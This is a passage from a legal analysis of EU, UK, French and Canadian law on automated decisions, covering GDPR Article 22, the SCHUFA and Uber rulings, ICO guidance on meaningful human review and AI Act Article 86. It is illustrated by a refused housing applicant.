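OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The Court of Justice did not decide how much an agency must reveal until February 2025, in a case against the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, CK. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the refusal followed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, even though CK's score was good. An Austrian court had already found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The court enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do to comply.

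The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation has to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", as quoted by the German privacy blog datenschutz-notizen. A complex formula is not enough, because few people could learn anything from it. One acceptable approach is to tell the person how far the result would have changed with different data. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must submit the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. SCHUFA's answer to OQ, that the factors and weights were secret, would no longer be sufficient.

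This kind of explanation would help someone contest a refusal. If CK learned that a different address would have produced a different result, she could check the address on file. If the housing applicant learned that the tool had counted another person's income as hers, she could point the officer to that specific error.

The housing applicant's difficulty is that the right to an explanation comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which covers automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". It requires an explanation "at least in those cases", so organisations may explain other decisions but don't have to. In CK's case the Austrian court had already settled that the rule applied. The housing applicant would first have to show either that the refusal of her application fell under Article 22 despite the officer's signature, or that the score was itself a decision in the SCHUFA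 sense. Until she does, she can ask for her personal data, including the score, but not for an account of how the tool produced it. To get that explanation she needs to show how heavily the office relied on the tool, which the explanation might have helped her to do.

Within two weeks of the new ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit reference agencies to alert its members to the right to information about credit scoring. In Hamburg, the data protection commissioner fined a finance company €492,000 in 2025. The company had automatically rejected credit card applications, some of them from people with good credit, and had not properly explained the rejections when customers asked. The commissioner did not need the SCHUFA reasoning because no employee took part in the decisions, but the customers would have had a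 much harder case if a clerk had clicked to confirm each rejection.

### Universal Versand and the refused payment method

The next case before the Court of Justice is about what counts as a significant effect and when a business needs to automate. Austria's supreme civil court, the Oberster Gerichtshof, sets out the facts in its request for a preliminary ruling, *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2025). The consumer association VKI sued Universal Versand, a mail-order company that receives 50,000 to 60,000 orders a month. About nine in ten customers pay on account or in instalments, so the company risks not being paid.

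When a new customer chooses one of these methods, the company's system automatically queries a credit agency. If the agency does not know the customer, the system refuses the chosen method. Otherwise, the customer is rated red, yellow or green. Red means refusal, green means acceptance, and an employee checks and decides the yellow cases. Whatever the result, the customer can still pay by credit card or PayPal. The company's privacy notice lists address, age and type of product among the data for its internal rating, and mentions that people who pay for their email provider are statistically less likely to default.

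Two lower courts found for the company. The appeal court thought losing one payment method was not significant while other reasonable ones remained, and that checking so many orders by hand was impossible in practice. The Oberster Gerichtshof leaned towards agreeing on the first point. But buying a washing machine in instalments is a form of credit, and the Court of Justice had found in SCHUFA that being refused a loan affects a consumer significantly, so the Oberster Gerichtshof was unsure.

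If Article 22 does apply, the company wants to use the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. The Austrian judges asked whether the automation has to be necessary, or only the decision. They believe the automation must be, and that it matters whether people could do the checks with reasonable effort. They also asked whether the company or the customer must prove which data the company used and whether those data are suitable for predicting default. Universal Versand had not told the court which data its rating used. The judges also questioned why a customer's absence from the agency's files should make a refusal necessary.

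An answer on proof would be relevant well beyond mail order. It would concern the data behind a score rather than how heavily someone relied on it, but in both cases the company knows facts that the customer does not. The reference does not challenge the yellow cases, in which an employee sees the rating and then decides. Those cases most resemble the housing officer's decision, but the Court can answer every question put to it without discussing them. The case still appears to be pending.

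### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The EU legislature may answer one of the Austrian questions before the Court does. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have replaced the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a rule that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. Read strictly, the existing and proposed rules allow the same decisions. The change from a prohibition to a permission still matters, because courts tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and have less reason to interpret the conditions for a permission that way. It would also have weakened the textual basis for the Court's statement in SCHUFA that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle.

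The Commission's change to the contract exception was more substantial. A business could rely on the exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means", which is the opposite of what the Oberster Gerichtshof thinks the present law requires. Universal Versand would no longer have to show that it could not hire enough people to check its orders.

The member states rejected the proposed new structure of Article 22. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council text that appeared to drop it. According to an April note to delegations, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the compromise "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". The compromise still kept the Commission's idea about contracts, as did the Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

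A wider contract exception would permit more automated refusals, but the three safeguards, including the right to contest, would still apply. Someone who wants to contest a decision would therefore lose less than the campaign against the change might suggest. The change would hurt people who would rather have had a human decide in the first place.

A less noticed part of the package could affect them more. The Commission proposed that organisations could refuse an access request from someone who abuses data protection rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". An organisation could have used that wording against a refused applicant who asks for her score mainly because she wants the flat. The Council's May draft instead requires the organisation to show that her intention was abusive. In November, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reported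 on a European Trade Union Institute study which concluded that the Commission's proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

The Council had hoped to settle its position in June, but Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from AAVIT, an industry association that had lobbied for the delay. The governments agreed only in October. In Parliament, the civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in late June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes it as largely preserving the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. Members have since tabled many amendments, and *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy organisation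 noyb, analyses more than 1,000 of them on data protection and electronic privacy.

As of early December 2026, Parliament still has no agreed position, and the 2016 text remains in force. Neither the Commission's wording nor the Council's May draft defines "decision" or specifies how heavily someone must rely on a score before the score counts as one. Courts would still have to work that out under either version.

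## How much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22

The housing officer's signature does not by itself take the refusal outside Article 22. If the officer merely passed on the score, the decision is still solely automated, and the applicant has rights under Article 22 that she would not have if the officer had reviewed the case properly. Regulators have tried to describe the difference since 2018, and a few courts have decided whether a company's staff were involved enough to take a decision outside the article.

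### The 2018 European guidelines

In February 2018 the EU's national data protection authorities completed joint guidelines on automated decisions, known as WP251. The central passage requires an organisation to make sure that human oversight is meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Spain's authority, the AEPD, repeats this passage in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*.

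The guidelines give two contrasting examples. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decisions are still solely automated. A decision is not solely automated if the system produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding. Most offices fall somewhere between these two examples. An officer may read only part of each file, or read files closely in the morning and skim them late in the afternoon.

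An office can show an officer's authority and competence with a job description and a training record, but these don't show whether the officer considered the data in a particular case.

An override rate cannot settle whether an officer had "actual influence" on decisions. An officer who studies 100 files and agrees with all 100 recommendations because they are correct changes no results, while a careless officer who rejects five at random changes five. It makes more sense to ask whether the officer would have departed from the recommendation if the file had called for it. That requires both the freedom to disagree and enough attention to notice a reason to do so.

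### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam courts

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested these ideas in Dutch courts. UK Human Rights Blog (2021) describes three cases brought by UK drivers and one Portuguese driver, who wanted fuller access to the data the companies held on them. The Amsterdam District Court decided all three in March 2021.

One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber agreed that software had flagged the drivers but said that people had decided to close the accounts. According to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a summary by the law firm De Clercq, Uber described a specialised team that investigated each signal using internal protocols and its own experience. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. Based on this explanation, the court found meaningful human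 intervention.

Ola did worse because it had used a fully automated system, with no human review, to make deductions from a driver's earnings. The court ordered Ola to explain the logic of that decision, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) note that no Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation before.

About five weeks later the same district court reached the opposite conclusion about Uber in a separate case. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court treated the dismissals as solely automated and gave Uber a week to restore the drivers' accounts. This was a default judgment. Uber had not taken part and complained, in a statement quoted in IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*, that the judgment was "automatic and not considered". Nobody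 had given the court any evidence about human review, so the case is not a ruling on what Uber's reviewers did, although people sometimes cite it as one.

The drivers in the March cases appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of the closed accounts. Uber made much the same argument as before, that its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated every time the software signalled possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court reasoned that Uber had not shown this work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". No one at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently.

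The two courts differed mainly over evidence. The district court accepted a description of Uber's procedure, while the Court of Appeal wanted to know what the staff had done. It was right to ask, because two people can satisfy a rule that they must agree by both clicking "confirm" within seconds. In practice, the ruling also left Uber to prove that its review was real, which is fair because only Uber knew what its staff in Kraków had done.

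The court went beyond WP251 when it considered whether anyone had contacted the drivers. Under WP251, a reviewer can consider all the relevant data without speaking to anyone. In a fraud case, the driver's explanation is often the most important missing fact, and an investigation is hard to take seriously if nobody asked for it. Not contacting the applicant would be weaker evidence against the housing officer, because the applicant had already described her circumstances on a form.

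Uber had to give the drivers the personal data behind the closures, so that they could check whether the data were accurate and whether Uber had used them lawfully. The drivers did not win their jobs back. Metikoš (2023) adds in a Dutch case note, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, that the companies had to disclose the factors in their automated decisions and the general weight of each. The court granted most of the drivers' requests across the three cases but refused one driver's. Uber did not comply, and in October 2023 the district court ordered it to pay penalties. The drivers' union, ADCU, puts these at €584,000 in *Uber ordered to pay €584 000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

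Ola also fared worse on appeal, where the drivers asked about its fraud probability score, its earnings profile and the way it allocated rides. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists allocating rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud scores among the processes at the two companies that the court classed as automated decisions. Some of these processes produce scores rather than outcomes, so the court had moved towards the SCHUFA position eight months before that judgment.

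### Decisions that take effect before anyone looks

Careful human review can also come too late. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's system temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

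Uber replied that its policies include human reviews, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Even if that is true of permanent closures for fraud, it would not answer the fine. The authority treated each temporary block as a separate decision, because a blocked driver earns nothing through Uber while waiting for a review. On this view, a human has to review the block before it starts. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, so no court has yet given a final ruling on the point.

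Some decisions are made too quickly for a person to realistically review them first. In 2026 a Dutch foundation brought a collective action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, over how Uber's system assigns rides to drivers and sets their pay for each one. The foundation argues that both are prohibited automated decisions. If it wins, Uber could hardly fix the problem by hiring people to approve every ride, and would have to rely on one of Article 22's exceptions or change the system.

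### Other courts on the human's role

Few other rulings examine a reviewer's conduct as closely as the Amsterdam appeal did. The Austrian jobseeker case comes closest. The Supreme Administrative Court sent it back for findings on whether the calculated prospects decisively guided the advisers.

Biber discusses two cases that show how courts can avoid deciding how much human involvement is enough. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague considered SyRI, a Dutch government system that flagged people to be investigated for possible benefit fraud. The court accepted that a risk report significantly affected the person it named. It declined to say whether the report was an automated decision under the GDPR, because the answer did not affect whether the legislation behind SyRI respected the right to private life. The court held that the legislation violated that right, and it did not have to consider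 what investigators did with the reports.

Italy's education ministry used software to assign teachers to posts and sent thousands to the wrong ones. In September 2019 an administrative court in Lazio held that software may play only "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role" in an administrative procedure, because an official must conduct the inquiry and make the judgment. The ruling rests on Italian public law and is stricter than Article 22, which allows fully automated decisions under certain conditions. It does not solve the housing applicant's problem, because her housing office would say that the score was auxiliary and that an official made the judgment, and the court did not explain how to tell when that is true.

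### The UK's new Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision's classification depends on whether human involvement was "meaningful". The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* does not define that word. Its only guidance is that anyone judging the question must consider how far profiling produced the decision.

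Classifying a decision as solely automated now has different consequences in the EU and the UK. The EU prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies. The UK generally allows them, but Article 22B restricts those that use sensitive information, such as health data, or rely on a legal basis called recognised legitimate interests. For most other decisions, the classification under Article 22A mainly determines whether the person gets the safeguards in Article 22C.

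*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the safeguards for automated decision-making (ADM), which include human intervention and a right to contest. The information an organisation gives about its decision must concern the person's own case. A refused borrower might need to know which data the system used, what period the data covered and what risk factors the system found. An organisation must act on a challenge within a month, or within three months if the request is complex and the organisation explains the delay.

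Article 22D lets the government change the boundary without a new Act. With Parliament's approval, a minister may make regulations stating that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could help people in the housing applicant's position, for instance by stating that a review by staff who see only the score does not count, but they could equally accept a quick check as sufficient.

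Parliament set a looser test than "meaningful" involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer with a "reject" button has that opportunity, even if the officer never uses it. Since Parliament chose different words for everyone else in the same section of the Act, the natural reading is that "meaningful" involvement in a housing office's decision requires more than having such a button.

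### What the UK regulator expects from a reviewer

The ICO published its draft on the meaning of Article 22A on 31 March 2026. For human involvement to be meaningful, according to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
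- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- consider the relevant data and the factors behind the decision.

The list is open-ended, and the ICO expects reviewers to apply it every time they decide about a person. Spot checks are therefore not enough. If an office checks one refusal in ten, the other nine have had no human involvement. The review must also come before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. The ICO also advises organisations to record what the reviewer did.

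The draft treats profiling as a reason to doubt that a human was in control, whereas the Act does not specify which way profiling counts. The ICO warns that profiling is often complex, so reviewers may find it difficult to explain or challenge the result. An organisation that relies heavily on a profile should therefore have to do more to show that its reviewer was in control.

The ICO gives an example of a decision with meaningful human involvement. A clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning.

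This example is an easy case because the manager can understand every entry, compare it with the rota and probably remember disruptions such as a train strike. A housing officer cannot check a priority score in the same way, because the score combines many facts into a judgment about the applicant. The example also leaves out how long the manager looked at the data and whether the employee had a chance to explain, so an employer could read it as approving even a brief look at the data by someone senior enough.

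The ICO's draft seems looser than the European guidelines (WP251) on one point. Under WP251, the reviewer should consider all the relevant data, while the last of the ICO's factors refers to the data "on which the decision was based". If the housing tool ignores attached documents, an officer could review everything behind the score without opening the applicant's medical letter. The better reading is that the officer's own decision should rest on the whole file, and the final guidance could easily make that clear.

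The ICO's consultation on the draft (ICO, 2026) closed on 29 May, and no final version appears to have been published by early December. Nor does there appear to be a final version of the planned statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will have to take into account when it enforces the law. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reported that the regulator was still gathering material for the code in October. The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice (Rijo, 2026). In the draft, "must" applies to the rules that review come before the effect and that involvement be more than a token gesture, while "should" applies to the five factors. None of these would bind a court, though it would probably find them useful.

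### Applying the factors to the four minutes

If the housing office is in England, only the officer's involvement is in doubt, because the draft gives refusing housing support as an example of a decision with legal effect.

The timing favours the office, because the officer looked at the file before signing and the refusal had no effect until then. The officer's authority depends on the office's actual rules, whatever the job description says. An officer who may grant priority against the score with a line of explanation has real authority, but one who needs a manager's approval and a two-page justification has much less. Training would have to cover this tool and the mistakes it tends to make, because an officer who knows only that "low" means refuse cannot properly question the result.

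The main difficulty is establishing what the officer considered. The applicant's file included the medical letter, which supported priority, and the rules let the officer decide how much weight to give it. If the officer read the letter, thought about it and still agreed with the score, the involvement was probably meaningful, even if the conclusion was wrong. If the officer saw "low priority", checked that the form was complete and signed, it probably was not. Four minutes is enough time for either, so the length of the review doesn't show which happened.

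The ICO's factors do not include time, which is a weakness, because time limits what even a well-trained reviewer with full authority can do. An officer expected to make 100 decisions in a seven-hour day has just over four minutes for each, with no breaks. That is plenty for an applicant who plainly fails the rules, but perhaps not for one with a disputed medical history. If every file gets the same four minutes, the hard cases are probably not getting a proper review. That pattern would be better evidence for an applicant than the length of her own review, because it shows the conditions under which the officer worked.

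The tool also profiles her, since it uses her personal data to predict how strong her need is. The more the refusal depends on that prediction, the more the office should have to show that the officer could question the prediction.

On these facts, her case could fall inside or outside Article 22, and the classification applies only to her. Another applicant with the same officer and the same score may have had a careful review, and would then have different rights. The office may not know which of its refusals Article 22 covers.

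### When better review removes a right

Two housing offices in England could use the same tool but leave refused applicants with different rights. If officers in the first office approve whatever the tool recommends, their decisions count as solely automated, so a refused applicant is entitled to an account of the decision, a chance to reply and a human review within a month or so. If officers in the second read every file closely, an applicant there gets a better decision but has none of these rights when it is still wrong.

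An applicant who wants to use Article 22C therefore has to argue that the officer did the job badly. The office's best defence is that the officer did the job properly, and if that defence succeeds, nobody has to consider whether the refusal was correct. Under the EU's rules, at least as the Amsterdam court reads them, the applicant also loses the right to an explanation. Metikoš criticises this result because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human makes, and the person refused has just as much reason to want it explained. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated.

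Organisations have an obvious reason to keep their decisions outside Article 22, or at least to say they do. The ICO observes in its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support". Only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported making automated decisions in 2024. In a separate survey of businesses that use AI, 84% said they check its outputs, but only 67% reported significant checking. All of this is self-reported, and the ICO has found reason to doubt some of it. According to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*, the ICO looked at recruitment and concluded that many employers who use automated tools are probably making solely automated decisions.

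The rule is still defensible, because the special rights exist for automated decisions that no person reviewed. If a competent person with the power to change the outcome has already examined the case, the applicant has had much of what human intervention would give her, without having to ask for it. Parliament accepted this reasoning for the police. They may withhold safeguards like those in Article 22C where, for example, telling a suspect would prejudice an investigation, provided that a person promptly reconsiders the decision and is meaningfully involved in doing so.

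Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of an office's refusals would be wrong if nobody reviewed them. In 60 the mistake is visible in the file, and in the other 40 only the applicant knows the missing fact. If the office reviews nothing but lets people contest, and 30 of the 100 do so and 24 succeed, 76 wrong refusals remain. If officers instead review every file and catch 45 of the 60 visible mistakes, 55 remain. Review helps more people in this example than the right to contest does, mainly because most of the people wrongly refused never use the right.

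But the 55 people still wrongly refused include all 40 in whose cases no officer could have found the mistake. If all 55 could also contest, and did so with the same success, about 13 more would get the right decision and 42 wrong refusals would remain. Careful review before the decision therefore makes a right to contest less necessary but doesn't replace it, because a challenge can bring in new evidence. In its draft, the ICO expects a reviewer who intervenes after a challenge to consider any new evidence from the person affected, but none of its five factors requires the first reviewer to ask for any.

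## Laws that cover decisions a person makes with AI advice

To use Article 22, the housing applicant has to argue that the officer did not really review her case. She does not need that argument under some newer laws, because they also apply when a person decides with the help of AI advice. Some of these laws apply only if the advice influenced the decision enough, while others apply whenever a system helped. Depending on the law, she would get anything from a full account of the system's part in her refusal to a few lines in a privacy policy.

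### The explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates AI systems as products, but Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision that affects them "on the basis of the output" of certain AI systems. The organisation, which the Act calls the deployer, must explain the role the system played and the "main elements" of the organisation's decision.

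Article 86 of the AI Act does not contain the word "solely". The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces the full text on its web page *Article 86*, below a short summary that refers to decisions "made by high-risk AI systems". A refused applicant who reads only the summary could wrongly conclude that the article does not cover her because an officer signed the decision.

*Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, traces Article 86 to amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position had contained anything like it. Article 86 was originally meant to fill the gap that Article 22 leaves when a person takes a significant part in a decision but still relies on an AI system's output. Wendehorst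 had recommended rights of this kind in an earlier opinion, so she is not a neutral interpreter of the article.

The right covers only the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except safety components of critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that screen job applicants, mark students' work, assess creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The Act's preamble includes housing assistance among those services, so the housing tool is very probably on the list. A private landlord's system for choosing tenants is not on the list unless it assesses their creditworthiness.

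The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, points out that this lets the person herself assess the harm. Nizioł also reads "any affected person" to include companies, which the GDPR does not protect.

### How much the advice has to matter

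The Act does not define "on the basis of". Recital 171 in the preamble appears to narrow the phrase, because it refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output. If that were the test, the housing office could reply that the officer had weighed the score along with everything else in the file, and the applicant would again have to argue about the four minutes.

Wendehorst and Dorffner read Article 86 more broadly. They think it covers, in principle, any use of a system that is by its nature capable of substantially influencing the result. Otherwise, they argue, it would add nothing to Article 22, which the SCHUFA judgment had extended to scores that others rely on heavily. But Parliament proposed Article 86 six months before that judgment, when even a narrow version would have added something.

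A better argument is that Article 86 requires the deployer to explain what role the system played, which would be strange if the right arose only when the system had the main role. Nizioł relies on the same wording to conclude that the article covers partly automated decisions.

On the broader reading, Article 86 covers both of the hypothetical housing offices compared earlier, because officers in both see a recommendation that could change a decision. This includes the office where the advice caused hardly any refusals. The applicant does not have to prove what her officer would have done without the advice.

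An organisation might instead deny that its system is high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that there is no right to an explanation when this is true of the system as supplied. But in their view, a deployer that bought a high-risk system and used it only for something minor would still have to explain that use. The housing office could not rely on the exemption anyway, because its system profiles people, and a listed system that does so is always high-risk.

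### What the explanation adds, and what it leaves out

The GDPR requires an organisation to explain the logic of a solely automated decision, but it can be difficult to give a useful explanation. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, note that AI systems find correlations rather than causes, and cite research that linked owning a dog to lower creditworthiness. A bank could truthfully tell a borrower that owning a dog had lowered her score without giving her a reason she could dispute.

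An account of the system's role avoids some of this difficulty, because much of it concerns people. The housing office could tell the applicant what her score was, what its officers are supposed to do with a low score, and which other documents the officer considered. If the medical letter is missing from that account, she has something to challenge without needing to know how the model works. Wendehorst and Dorffner consider this account the main thing Article 86 adds to existing law. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so for a solely automated refusal she would look to the GDPR first.

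Article 86 gives her no right to contest the decision, correct the data or have another person review the case. According to recital 171, the explanation should help people exercise their rights, but those rights have to come from outside Article 86. In the housing case, she would have to seek an internal review, appeal or go to court.

The right to an explanation is also hard to enforce. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of many of a deployer's duties, but these fines do not cover Article 86. Member states must still provide effective penalties of their own. The 2026 amendments allow the Commission's AI Office to fine some companies for breaching any provision of the Act, but it can fine a deployer only if the deployer or another part of the same business also supplied the system. It could not fine a housing office that had bought its tool from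 someone else.

Wendehorst and Dorffner find that Austrian law makes it hard to act against a public body that ignores a request for an explanation. A person normally goes to court against an official decision, and an authority that ignores the request has not made one. They recommend that Austria create a specific remedy. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks AI systems, but unlike a GDPR complaint, this is not a procedure for enforcing an individual's rights.

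EU legislators have gone further for people who work through online platforms. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports, so it would still apply if a person signed off on the decision. A driver or courier can demand an explanation and then ask the platform to review the decision. Article 86 does not provide for such a review. The platform has two weeks to give a reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it cannot, offer compensation.

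### When the AI Act's rights begin

A person can ask for an explanation only if she knows that an AI system was involved. Article 26(11) of the AI Act therefore requires deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or assist in making them, to inform those people that they are subject to the use of such a system. As Wendehorst and Dorffner observe, this duty is considerably wider than Article 86. It covers any assistance with a decision, whether or not the decision has significant effects.

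Articles 26(11) and 86 were both due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed only Article 26(11). FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems, and that the change was published in the Official Journal nine days before the original deadline. Under the amended provision on dates, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act as a whole still applies from 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 26(11) is in Section 3 of that chapter, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendments did not postpone.

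Article 86 has therefore applied since August, at least formally, but it is doubtful that anyone can use it yet. Article 6(2), the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so it has not started to apply. An applicant could answer that Article 86 identifies the systems by referring to the list in Annex III, and that the list already exists.

The other obstacle, which is harder to overcome, is the amended Article 111(2). It covers systems already on the market or in use before Chapter III starts to apply on 2 December 2027. The Act applies to the operators of these systems, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. On a literal reading, then, Article 86 does not apply for now to any system that helps with decisions today. Article 111(2) refers to the whole Regulation and makes an exception only for the prohibited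 practices in Article 5. A court could still decide that it concerns only the postponed duties, because the long gap between the two dates looks like a by-product of the postponement.

On the literal reading, both the explanation and the notice depend on when the system came into use:

- If a housing office or bank starts using a new listed system on or after 2 December 2027, both duties apply from the start.
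- If a system was in use before that date and its design changes significantly afterwards, they apply from the change.
- If a public authority keeps using an older system without such a change, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply.
- If a private bank does the same, no date applies.

FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities. The housing applicant could therefore wait nearly four years for an explanation that formally became available in August 2026. The bank's customer might never get one under the AI Act, but she keeps her GDPR rights if the score counts as a decision.

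Even if people can already use Article 86, the duty to give notice under Article 26(11) does not apply until December 2027. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest a partial solution for people who suspect that an AI system was involved but can't prove it. They would require the organisation to give some account of how it reached its decision if there are objective signs that it used AI, such as frequent use of these systems in its sector. They add that courts should not demand too much, because it is hard for an organisation to prove that it did not use a system.

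### Two references from Sofia

The Sofia District Court has sent the Court of Justice two cases that raise questions about Article 86, but neither is a good test of it.

In Case C-806/24, the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over unpaid bills. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports his argument that Article 86 covered the company's automatic fee calculation system. The Official Journal's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists the Bulgarian court's 17 questions, including whether the customer may learn which algorithm produced his invoices and whether a judge may demand the source code. Others concern ordinary consumer law, such as how much a company may charge when a contract ends early. Calculating a phone bill is not a use listed in Annex III, so the customer would probably have no right under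 Article 86 even if it had applied at the time.

The Court of Justice may already have decided this case. NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* (2026), covering October, describes a ruling against excessive charges for ending telecoms contracts early, the subject of several of the Bulgarian questions. The Court could answer those questions under consumer law without interpreting Article 86.

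The other case, C-245/25, is a dispute between two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins. An expert witness used software to help produce a report that the court intended to base its judgment on, and he checked the software's calculations against his own professional knowledge. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending. One of the ten questions is whether an expert satisfies the right to an explanation by verifying the result. The answer should be no, because checking a result does not explain it to the affected person. Annex III covers systems used by or on behalf of judicial authorities, and it is not obvious that an expert is a judicial authority or acts on behalf of one. EU Law Radar suggests that the Court could borrow from SCHUFA and ask whether the judge draws strongly on the software's output, regardless of who runs the software.

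In the final question of the DZI case, the Bulgarian court asks whether the Act covers legal relationships that began before it applied but still have effects afterwards. The answer could matter to the housing applicant, because a refusal of priority in 2026 may well keep her waiting for a home in 2028. Smith (2026) argued in May, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, that neither case could yet succeed on Article 86, and that both have problems besides timing.

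### Public bodies in France and Canada

French administrative law has required both notice and an explanation for much longer. Under Article L311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration, introduced by a 2016 statute, an individual decision taken "on the basis of" algorithmic processing must state this explicitly. The processing does not have to be the only basis for the decision. The article also does not mention AI, so a traditional points formula is enough to trigger the requirement.

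If the affected person asks, the authority must tell her how much and in what way the processing contributed to the decision. It must also disclose the data used and their sources, the operations carried out, and the parameters and any weights applied in her case. These requirements are more specific than Article 86's. The housing applicant could learn that the tool gave no weight to medical letters, or that it took her income from an out-of-date record.

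The law has exceptions for secrets such as those protecting national defence or criminal investigations. Under the French data protection statute, leaving out the required notice makes a fully automated administrative decision void, but this rule does not cover a decision that an official made with algorithmic help. Article L311-3-1 itself does not provide for human review, but other French law partly makes up for this by generally letting people ask an authority to reconsider any administrative decision.

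Students who applied to French universities through the national platform Parcoursup faced another limit on disclosure. Universities used algorithms to help rank applications, and a special provision exempted their selection committees from the ordinary disclosure rules. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld that provision, on condition that each university publish its criteria after the admissions round and state how far it had used algorithms. This general information does not include the weights applied to a rejected student's own file.

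Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which federal departments have had to follow since April 2020, has an even broader trigger. It defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Before using a system, a department must assess its likely impact and place it in one of four levels. The higher levels, where the consequences for people are more serious, have stricter requirements.

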